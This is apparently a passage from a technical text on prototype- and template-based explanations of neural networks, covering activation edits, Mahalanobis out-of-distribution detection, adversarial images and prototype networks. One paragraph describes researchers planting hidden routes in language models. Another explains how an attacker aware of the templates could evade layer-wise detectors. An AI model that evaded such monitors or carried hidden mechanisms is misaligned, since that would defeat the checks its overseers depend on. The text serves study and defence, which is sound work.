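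Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, developed a method for this problem that begins by explaining each class separately. They take 500 images that the network assigns to the class and keep the activations of the regions that contribute positively to the class's logit. They then split these activations into four recurring patterns and represent each pattern by the image crops whose activations resemble it most.

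They test such an explanation by stacking one crop for each pattern into a single picture and running it through the network. They use only crops that the network doesn't assign to the class on their own. A ResNet50 gave the stacked picture the intended label for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For "basketball", the network had labelled the four crops as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but it labelled the stack as a basketball with a probability of 0.96. With only two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a gym floor, the probability was 0.87. These results are good evidence that the patterns matter to the network, and the basketball example also exposes a shortcut feature.

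The test failed for the Alaskan malamute, a sled dog that closely resembles the Siberian husky. In a second ResNet50, trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, the stacked malamute picture scored 0.42 for husky and 0.26 for malamute. Both explanations consisted mostly of dog faces.

To contrast the two breeds, Herdt and Otero Baguer train a small linear classifier to separate the breeds' activations. They then keep the regions on the malamute side of its boundary, give more weight to those further from the boundary, and extract four patterns again. The new stack scores 0.81 for malamute. Only one of its patterns shows a dog's head, and three show grass.

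To test the effect of grass, they pasted a patch of it into 128 images that the network had labelled as huskies. They compared the grass patch with a black patch, because any patch hides part of the picture, and with crops for the malamute patterns.

| Inserted patch | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 |
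| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Malamute pattern with a tail | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Malamute pattern with a head | 0.444 | 0.325 |

Grass moved the probabilities in the expected direction, but only slightly, and husky stayed ahead on average. The head greatly raised both probabilities, husky's more than malamute's. A feature can therefore strongly support the predicted class without being a reason to choose it over a competing class.

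The success rate of 91.1% applies only to explanations of single classes. To test the contrasts, Herdt and Otero Baguer shifted the activations of images of one class along the linear classifier's weights, towards another class. At the ResNet50's last block of layers, the average probability of the other class rose from 0.000 to 0.995. At an earlier block it reached only 0.375. The 0.995 is less impressive than it looks, because only pooling and the linear head come after the last block. If a direction favours one logit over all the others, a large enough shift along it must change the prediction. The researchers also picked the target classes at random, so most pairs were probably much easier to separate than a malamute and a husky.

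### Close templates and confused classes

The distance between two class templates should give some idea of how often the network confuses the classes. If both classes scatter around their means with standard deviation σ in every direction, the nearest-class-mean rule mislabels any sample that falls more than halfway toward the other class's mean. This happens to about 2.3% of samples when the means are 4σ apart and about 16% when they are 2σ apart.

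Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017), in *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, looked for this relationship in two small networks trained on MNIST digits. Their templates, which they call class pathways, come from the network's weights rather than from average activations. They give each unit in the last hidden layer its weight for the class's output, then work backwards through the earlier layers. When they added noise to the images, 80.8% of the fully connected network's 1,954 errors went to one of the four classes nearest to the true one, as did 81.2% of the convolutional network's 2,909 errors. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the share would be 44%.

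However, much of this result comes from a single confusion. In the convolutional network, 1,391 of the errors were ones mistaken for eights, and eight is only the fourth-nearest class to one. Counting only the three nearest classes would lower the share to at most 33%, no better than an even spread. In the fully connected network, where 504 ones were mistaken for eights, it would fall to at most 55%. Noise may have made many digits look like an eight to these networks. The distance between templates can suggest which classes to examine for confusion, but counting the actual errors is easy and more reliable.

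### Changing the activations

You can test directly whether a difference matters by changing the activations, rerunning the later layers and looking at the logits. In the meadow photograph, the margin between the zebra and horse logits changes as follows.

| Change to (8, 5, 12) | Zebra logit minus horse logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Zebra |
| Move grass to the zebra mean, 4 | 3 | Zebra |
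| Move stripes to the zebra mean, 6 | 5 | Zebra |
| Set stripes to 0 | −7 | Horse |

Moving a unit to its template value shows how the sample's deviation affects the prediction, while setting it to zero shows whether the prediction depends on that unit's activation at all. Setting the unit to zero can be confusing for an underused feature, because it removes what little of the feature is present.

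Changing units one at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which rises with h₁ + h₂ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If h₁ and h₂ are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves the result at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. It therefore makes sense to test the deviating units together as well as separately.

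The number of units deleted also affects what a deletion test can show. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, using more prototypes per class hardly changed the overall faithfulness scores, but improved them when they deleted only the most relevant 10% of units. A prototype closer to the image seems to help find the few units that matter most, but not rank the rest.

### Edits that leave the natural range

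An edit can produce activations that no real input would cause, and later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to their normal operation. This can happen even when the edit moves a sample towards its template. For example, if two units again have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the class mean is (0, 0), a sample at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. Moving only the first unit to its mean gives (0, 2), with a distance of 4.6. The edited vector is closer to the mean in straight-line distance but far more unusual.

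Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example in which such an edit misleads. Four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network answers A if the sum of the three is above zero:

- first unit: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- second unit: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- third unit: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

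Class A has two kinds of sample, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a sum of 0. The third unit is silent for all four. A's mean minus B's mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B sample gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a sum of 0.5, so the answer changes to A as expected. But the whole sum comes from the third unit, which no natural sample activates. The experiment appears to confirm that the difference between the means is what the network uses to recognise A, when the edit actually worked through a route that the network never uses. (The second B sample also changes to A, through the first unit, which real A samples do use.)

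Editing towards a class mean can also remove the correct answer. With the same numbers, A's mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and its sum is 0, so replacing an A sample's activations with the template of its own class would remove the answer A. As in the earlier example of a class with two clusters, the mean lies where no sample does. Moving the sample towards the nearest prototype or a real sample avoids this.

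An edit may also look harmless until something else changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a separate context-dependent value to their network. The network classifies the edited B sample as A when that value is below 0.75 and as C when it is between 0.75 and 1, a range in which it would not classify any natural sample as C. Testing an edit in only one context can't rule this out.

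An unnatural change to an activation is harmless if the later layers don't use the changed part, as the toy head doesn't use the grass unit, because the change then can't affect the prediction. For other changes, Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether the edit switches on ReLUs that are off for natural samples, and pulling edited vectors back into the region that natural samples occupy. In their example, pulling the vector back between the two A samples removes the answer A, which they take as confirmation that the edit worked only by leaving that region. But the vector returns to the class mean, which is not a natural activation either.

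Measuring how far an edited vector lies from natural ones doesn't reliably identify misleading edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test sentence, so the researchers knew which edits depended on them. Among edits that produced the intended answer in a task about the gender of pronouns, those that worked through a planted route were usually closer to natural activations than genuine edits were.

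Liu and Chen got better results from a test on the later layers. They held every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin between the answers disappeared. When the planted route had pushed single units outside their usual range, a misleading edit scored higher than a genuine one in 82% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. The test was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

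When the same four models were tested without planted routes, at most 0.2% of the successful edits that added a multiple of the difference between class means depended heavily on units outside their natural range. This suggests that failures in which a normally silent unit switches on are rare. But when planted routes kept every unit in range, the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of the misleading edits, so the low rate doesn't show that failures with every unit in range are rare.

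## Inputs that fit no template, and inputs altered to fit the wrong one

Every input has a nearest template, even if it belongs to none of the classes. Suppose a photograph of a striped deckchair produces activations of (0, 9) in the horse and zebra network. The zebra mean at (8, 6) is 8.5 units away and the horse mean at (8, 1) is 11.3 units away, so the explanation would be "closest to zebra". The head also misclassifies the deckchair as a zebra, with a zebra logit of 5.5, compared with 2.5 for an average zebra.

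The deckchair is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. Only the absolute distance reveals this, because real zebras don't lie 8.5 units from their own mean. An explanation should therefore report that distance alongside the normal distances for the class.

### Setting a threshold

The distances from the zebra mean to a few hundred held-out zebras show what distance is normal. These zebras must be ones that were not used to train the network or build the template. If 190 out of 200 lie within 2.4 units, a threshold of 2.4 will flag about 5% of new zebras as unfamiliar. Whoever sets the threshold chooses this false alarm rate.

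A threshold set from the template's own samples instead can be much too low. In the earlier example with 512 units and a template averaged from ten samples, new members of the class lie about 23.7 from the template. The ten samples lie only about 21.5 from it, because each pulled the average towards itself. The largest of their ten distances would be about 22.5, and a threshold set there would reject more than nine in ten new members.

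The false alarm rate is also less predictable with fewer held-out samples. With 19 samples, setting the threshold at the largest distance gives a false alarm rate of 5% on average, but there is a one in ten chance that the true rate is above 11%. With 999 samples and the threshold at the 950th smallest distance, the true rate is usually within one percentage point of 5%.

A single threshold for all classes spreads false alarms unevenly, since some classes are more scattered than others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) set one threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet test images. The rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, whereas rejecting 5% of the 50,000 validation images at random would affect about 920. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this, provided each class has enough held-out samples.

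When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar and the detector catches eight of them. At a 5% false alarm rate, it also flags about 50 ordinary photographs, so about one in seven flagged photographs is unfamiliar.

Researchers usually fix the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts as well. They call this share FPR@95, and lower is better. ("False positive" here means an unfamiliar input that passed as familiar, which is the opposite of a false alarm.)

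### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known detector based on class templates, which works on an already trained network.

1. Compute the mean of each class and one covariance shared by all classes.
2. For a new image, find the class mean with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance.
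3. Change every pixel very slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and measure the distance again. Lee and colleagues found that this separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly.
4. Do the same at the end of each block of layers, and combine the distances in a weighted sum.
5. Flag the image if the result is above the threshold.

One experiment tested whether a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 could detect photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as unfamiliar. The table shows the share of these photographs it detected while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

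| Score | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability from the network | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance at the last layer | 54.5% |
| Same, with the pixel change | 92.3% |
| Same, with earlier layers but no pixel change | 91.5% |
| Same, with both | 96.4% |

A template explanation would normally report the distance to the class means at the last layer, but that distance missed almost half of the house numbers. Most of the improvement came from the two additions. Earlier layers can help because they retain details of the input that the last layer discards.

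The additions also had an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have, because Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar collection used for the test. When they tuned on deliberately altered familiar images instead, detection fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The lower figures are a better guide to how the detector handles inputs that nobody anticipated.

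### Inputs close to the training classes

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Detection is much harder when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, as CIFAR-10 images do for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction in activation space. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that in the 120 directions with the most variance, the unfamiliar images were clearly further from the class means than familiar ones. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which were so numerous that their terms hid this difference and made the unfamiliar images hard to detect.

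In a hypothetical layer, one direction separates two classes, whose means are at 10 and −10. Both classes have a mean of 0 in 400 other directions, and the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. A familiar sample has a squared distance of about 401 from its class mean, give or take 28. An unfamiliar sample at 5 in the separating direction, but ordinary in all the others, has a squared distance of about 25 + 400 = 425 from the nearer class mean. The difference of 24 is smaller than the normal variation between familiar samples.

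Ren and colleagues' remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared distance to a single bell-shaped cloud fitted to all the training data, ignoring the class labels:

relative distance to class c = (distance to class c)² − (distance to the overall cloud)²

In the invented layer, the overall cloud has a variance of 101 in the first direction, because it covers both classes, and 1 in each of the others. The 400 shared directions therefore contribute the same amount to both terms and cancel. The difference is about 0 for the familiar sample and 25 − 25/101 ≈ 24.8 for the unfamiliar one, so the two are easy to tell apart.

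The same cancellation can hide abnormal samples. A sample at 10 in the first direction and 30 in one of the shared directions is plainly abnormal, with an ordinary squared distance of about 1,300. But the extra 900 appears in both terms, so its relative distance looks normal. Both distances are therefore worth reporting.

Ren and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative version raised the AUROC from about 75% to 81%. However, using the network's highest class probability as the score, which requires no templates, gave 80%.

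The benefit also depended on training. With a vision transformer that had not been trained on CIFAR-100, the relative version raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9%. After training on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Training for longer can also make the ordinary distance worse, so a threshold set for one version of a network may not suit the next. On a task with bacterial DNA, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between two points in training, while the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%.

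Ordinary Mahalanobis distance still struggled with such inputs in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), which tested it on a ResNet18.

### When a blank image fits too well

The Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails to flag inputs as unfamiliar even when they should be easy to detect, such as a black or single-colour image. Müller and Hein traced this to the length of the activation vector. Images with little variation tend to produce short vectors, and in many networks a short vector gets a small distance whether or not the input is familiar.

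This can happen even when the class is a round cloud, as in the earlier example with 512 units, where a typical member lies 22.6 from the class mean. If the mean has a length of 15, an image whose activations are almost all zero lies only about 15 from it. That image is closer to the mean than nearly every real member of the class, so a threshold that flags only large distances will not flag it.

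Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every activation vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In the example, the vector of a real member has a cosine of about 0.55 with the class mean, while a very short vector pointing in a random direction has a cosine near 0. After scaling, the short vector's length no longer hides this difference in direction when the distance is computed. They tested this on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted the detector as failing on a kind if it accepted more than 10% of those images. With a SwinV2 network, the ordinary distance failed on ten of the 17 kinds and the scaled version on none.

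They also compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, using five collections of unfamiliar images. These are the average shares of unfamiliar images the detectors accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled vectors | 38.9% |
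| Mahalanobis, scaled vectors | 34.9% |

Scaling improved the ordinary distance on all but three networks. On one of the exceptions, a large vision transformer whose vector lengths were already well behaved, the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Both versions are therefore worth trying on a given network. Even the method with the best average still accepted about a third of unfamiliar images.

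### Using the arrangement of all the templates

The detectors so far mainly use the distance to the nearest template, but the distances to the other templates are also informative. Under neural collapse, the class means are equally far apart, so a familiar sample should be close to one and about equally far from the rest. *MahaVar* adds the variance of these distances to the score. If the squared distances to five classes are 20, 100, 100, 100 and 100, their variance is 1,024. If the nearest is 80, the variance drops to 64, which suggests that the input doesn't belong to any class. The paper reports better detection than with scaled Mahalanobis distance alone. It also notes a limit, which is that 1,000 class means can't all be equally far apart in a layer with 768 units.

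NECO, from Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, uses the same geometry without measuring the distance to any particular template. They observed that, late in training, the average activation vector of unfamiliar images tends to be at right angles to the class means. Their score is the share of a vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training data:

NECO score = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

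where P projects h onto those directions. If the main directions are the first two of three units, an activation vector of (4, 3, 0) scores 1, while (1, 0, 5) scores about 0.2. A vector halfway between two class means can also score 1, so a high score doesn't show that the input fits any one class. In Müller and Hein's comparison, NECO accepted 46.0% of unfamiliar images on average, more than ordinary Mahalanobis distance, although it did much better than that distance on some networks.

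Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a benchmark from 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set that show nothing from its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". These pictures are unusually hard to reject because people had originally accepted them as members of a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight trained classifiers. Mahalanobis methods did best on six of the eight, each time with scaled vectors, but the best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the pictures. With a ResNet50, even the best detector accepted 80.2%. An ordinary distance to the nearest template is therefore weak evidence that an input belongs to that class, especially when the input could be a close relative of the class.

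### Images altered to change the prediction

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to change the network's prediction. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that neural collapse would make networks more resistant to such alterations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, using two convolutional networks trained until their last layers had collapsed. They altered each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range, and accuracy fell to 0%. Random noise of similar size barely affected the collapse.

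The altered images' activation vectors moved close to the direction of a wrong class's mean, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". An attack only has to move the vector far enough from the correct class to change the prediction, so the images could have ended up somewhere between the templates. In a collapsed ten-class network, the centred class means are about 96 degrees apart, and the leap covered most of that angle. At the last layer, such an image matches the wrong class's template well and shows no sign of the original class.

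The altered images' vectors varied more in length and clustered less tightly around the means than those of ordinary images. Euclidean distance might therefore flag some of them, but cosine similarity would ignore differences in length. Results from Lee and colleagues' detector, which combines distances from several layers, give some support to the idea that attacks change activations in detectable ways. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 91.6% to 99.9% across four kinds of attack when they tuned it on the kind being tested. When they tuned it only on the simplest attack, the AUROC for one of the others fell to 78.1%.

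### Comparing layers

Su and colleagues also applied the nearest-class-mean rule at earlier layers, where the altered images were as tightly clustered as the originals. Class means from early layers assigned about 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to their original class, in both training and test data. Guessing would get 10% right, and the full network got none right. The original class is therefore often still recognisable in the early layers, and the later layers turn a small change into a different answer. But the early templates were wrong for about 60% of the images, so they can't replace the network's decision.

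For a single decision, this suggests listing the nearest template at each layer. If a horse photograph is nearest to "horse" in the first few blocks and to "zebra" from the fourth onwards, the fourth block is a good place to look for what changed the outcome. The switch alone doesn't prove tampering, because the nearest template in early layers often differs from the final prediction on ordinary images too, as Ben-Shaul and Dekel found. If a layer's templates match the network's prediction on only 60% of untouched images, treating every mismatch as an attack would flag 400 of every 1,000 untouched images. Mismatches, like distances, have to be compared with what is usual on held-out images.

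Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, makes the templates more resistant. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the activations for original and altered training images collapsed to the same class means, and the nearest-class-mean rule classified both correctly. This resistance carried over poorly to new images, where accuracy under attack was below 40%. Another training method made networks resistant without collapse, so resistance doesn't require well-formed templates.

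All these results for ordinary networks assume that the attacker is trying to change only the network's output. Someone who also knows the templates can look for an alteration that changes the prediction and brings the activations at every monitored layer close to the wrong class's templates. The distances, like the logits, vary smoothly with the pixels, and the third step of Lee and colleagues' detector uses small pixel changes to reduce them. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) examines the vulnerability of detectors. Su and colleagues didn't test an attack on the templates, so early layers may not keep the reported 40% accuracy against one. If such an attack succeeded, every layer would match the wrong class at a normal distance, and comparing layers would make the false explanation look more convincing.

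## Networks built to decide by comparison with prototypes

The class whose template matches best can differ from the class a network chooses, because an ordinary classification head doesn't use the templates. Some researchers avoid this by building networks whose last step compares activations with prototypes, so the distances in the explanation are the ones that determine the class. This explains only the last step, because the encoder, which turns the picture into activations, remains as hard to interpret as in any other network.

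### Whole-image prototypes with a decoder

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described an early network of this kind. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector. The next layer stores a set of prototypes and computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each one. The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these distances. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype with a weight of −1 and all other weights are zero, so the network picks the class of the nearest prototype. Usually the network learns the weights, and every distance can affect every class.

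A decoder, trained together with the encoder, turns vectors back into images. Feeding it a prototype produces a picture of that prototype. For the picture to be realistic, the prototype has to lie where real images lie, so the training objective has four parts:

classification error + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

- R is the average squared difference between a training image and its decoded copy.
- R₁ is the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training image's vector.
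- R₂ is the average squared distance from a training image's vector to the nearest prototype.

Suppose each vector is a single number and the two training images lie at 0 and 10. Two prototypes at 0 give R₁ = 0, but R₂ = 50 because the second image has no prototype nearby. Prototypes at 0, 5 and 10 give R₂ = 0, but R₁ = 8.3 because no image lies near 5. In tests on rendered pictures of cars, leaving out R₁ produced prototypes that didn't look like real images. Leaving out R₂ produced prototypes that resembled each other and didn't cover all the data.

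Using prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly on these simple images. With 15 prototypes for the ten MNIST digits, the network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for a comparable ordinary network. On the car images, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% compared with 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

Even in these networks, the prototype images alone can mislead. One MNIST prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for the class "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8", so a large distance from it lowers the logits for 7 and 8 more than the logit for 2. The weights also show that the network works largely by elimination. An image of a 6 is far from the prototypes of other digits, and multiplying those large distances by negative weights lowers the other digits' logits.

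### Part prototypes in ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder doesn't produce realistic prototypes when the training data are natural photographs. The paper's network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares prototypes with regions of the image instead of the whole image. For bird photographs, the encoder outputs a 7 × 7 grid of region vectors, and each of the 200 species has ten part prototypes. The network then computes its logits in four steps.

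1. Measure the squared distance d² between every region vector and every prototype.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
3. For each prototype, keep only the highest similarity over all 49 regions.
4. Multiply these scores by the final layer's weights and add them up for each class.

With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the similarities are as follows.

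| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when a region matches a prototype exactly. Differences between close matches affect the score much more than differences between poor ones. Reducing the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.2 to the score, while reducing it from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an image of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for the species' head prototype and 4.392 for its wing prototype. The network weighted these scores and added them to the class's other weighted scores.

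Training has three stages. In the first, the final layer's weights are fixed at 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The encoder and the prototypes are adjusted to reduce the classification error plus two extra terms. The cluster term is the smallest squared distance between any region of the image and any prototype of its own class. The separation term is minus the smallest squared distance to a prototype of any other class. If these distances for an image of a sparrow are 0.2 to a sparrow prototype and 3 to another species' prototype, the terms are 0.2 and −3. Training lowers both terms, which pulls the image's regions towards its own class's prototypes and away from the others.

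The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest region vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, which can be shown to the user. The last stage adjusts the final layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it must be a finch because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

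Replacing the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class's logit is far enough above the others. But with ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least about 13.9, which makes the second most likely class less than a millionth as probable as the correct one. The guarantee therefore covers only extremely confident predictions, so it makes sense to measure accuracy again after replacing the prototypes.

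In 2018, ProtoPNet's cost in accuracy depended on the encoder. These are the results on cropped photographs from CUB-200.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it also tripled the number of prototypes behind each decision.

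### Replacing the head of a trained network

ProtoPNet requires a new training run with several extra settings. KMEx, the method of Gautam and colleagues mentioned earlier, avoids this by keeping a trained encoder and replacing only the head with one that assigns each input the class of its nearest k-means prototype. On seven image collections, its accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points below that of the original ResNet34. On CIFAR-10, it scored 85.3% against 85.6%.

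Gautam and colleagues say that KMEx isn't strictly a post-hoc method, because it produces "another model". As in the noise-cancelling example, the new model and the original can disagree. Someone who is free to deploy the new model can rely on its nearest prototype to explain its decisions, but not to explain a decision the original model has already made.

Gautam and colleagues also compared maps of the pixels that influenced each model's output. On MNIST, the divergence from the original network's maps was 0.13 for KMEx and 0.75 for a ProtoPNet that used whole-image prototypes, where zero would mean identical maps. KMEx's low value is good evidence that it and the original network process the image similarly, as expected from their shared encoder, but weaker evidence that their heads use the activations in the same way.

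The same study found that many of ProtoPNet's prototypes were never the closest match for any training image. The share ranged from 16% on a dataset of sketches to 70% on a dataset of faces, while KMEx had no such prototypes. Gautam and colleagues call this "ghosting" and argue that it gives a false impression of which concepts the model needs. A prototype that is never the nearest has no effect in a nearest-prototype classifier, but ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes, so one that always comes second can still change the prediction.

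Choosing the nearest prototype doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIC* that if a head applies softmax to negative squared distances, at least one stored example will always seem similar to the input. The striped deckchair from the previous section had squared distances of 73 from the zebra mean and 128 from the horse mean, so such a head would give "zebra" a probability of almost 100%. ProtoPNet's similarity formula would turn the same distances into scores of 0.014 and 0.008. With weights of 1 for the matching class and 0 for the other, the probabilities would be close to 50% each, and the low scores would show that neither prototype fits.

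### What later designs changed

Later designs mostly changed how many prototypes a network has and which classes can use them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes several, including ProtoPShare, which merges prototypes from different classes after training, and ProtoTree, which replaces the final layer with a decision tree. Other researchers have replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer.

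ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes from the start. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns one prototype to each slot. ProtoPool also changes a prototype's score to its highest similarity minus its average similarity over all image regions. A prototype with a similarity of 4 in one of 49 regions and 0 elsewhere scores about 3.9, while one with a similarity of 4 everywhere scores 0. This favours prototypes that match a specific part of the image over those that match a uniform background.

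PIP-Net treats each unit in the encoder's output as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. A softmax makes the units' values in each region add up to 1, which encourages each region to belong to a single prototype. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same image, and the objective rewards it for assigning corresponding regions to the same prototype. The final layer has no negative weights, so a match can only count in favour of a class.

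Schlinge and colleagues trained all three designs with a ResNet-50 encoder on images of birds (CUB-200), cars, and ten kinds of animal whose backgrounds differed between training and test images. They counted a prototype as active for an image if its score was more than a tenth of the highest score for that image.

| Design | Birds: accuracy | Birds: active prototypes | Cars: accuracy | Cars: active prototypes | Animals: accuracy | Animals: active prototypes |
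|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 1,348 | 82.6% | 1,198 | 90.0% | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 168 | 83.3% | 170 | 89.9% | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 68 | 85.8% | 69 | 91.4% | 71 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all three, but in one respect its training departed less from its original recipe than the others' did, because that recipe already included altering colours and brightness. Schlinge and colleagues also warn that their set-up wasn't optimal for any of the designs. PIP-Net's number of active prototypes hardly varied, possibly because each of the 49 regions activates about one prototype regardless of the task. It had far fewer active prototypes than ProtoPNet on the birds, but far more on the ten animals.

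Any single class score in ProtoPNet is simpler than the count of 1,348 prototypes suggests. On the birds, about 99.3% of the final-layer weights were practically zero, leaving an average of 14 prototypes per class with non-negligible weight. For any given species, most of the active prototypes therefore affected only the logits of other species, but they still matter because the prediction depends on all 200 logits.

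Chen and colleagues proposed removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1% on the birds and from 82.6% to 81.8% on the cars. They concluded that background prototypes contribute to the decisions, but the evidence is weak because the drops are smaller than the variation between training runs and accuracy on the ten animals rose slightly.

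Among newer variants, *OPAL* (2026) uses orthonormal prototypes, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. *ProtoQuant* (2026) quantizes part prototypes, which means restricting their values to a limited set.

### The encoder before the comparison

All these designs show how activations lead to a class, but not how the picture leads to the activations. Suppose an encoder produces the same region vector for a zebra's stripes and for a striped watermark. Both would match a stripe prototype perfectly, with a similarity of 9.21, and every later step would be identical. The comparison would accurately describe the last step, but it couldn't reveal that the encoder had confused the two. Li and colleagues say that their network only partially reveals how it reached a classification.

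Wolf and colleagues designed their network, SIC, to make the encoder traceable as well. Like KMEx, SIC runs k-means on the activation vectors of each class, but after every pass through the training data it replaces each centre with the nearest vector from a real image. To compute a class's logit, it sums the input's similarities to that class's stored vectors, divides the sum by a constant, and adds a fixed bias.

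The encoder consists of B-cos layers, which Böhle and colleagues had developed earlier. An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its input x with a weight vector w. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and raises the cosine between the two vectors to a power B, while keeping its sign:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of the cosine

For an input of length 5 and B = 2, a cosine of 0.8 gives an output of 3.2 instead of the ordinary dot product's 4, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.2 instead of 1. Units therefore respond strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as their weights, so training pushes the weights to line up with important patterns in the data.

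For any given image, the encoder is equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix, much as a ReLU network is once we know which units are active. B-cos layers have no biases, so the encoder adds no constant term and the contributions of the pixels add up to the similarity score. Wolf and colleagues report accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on dog breeds, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

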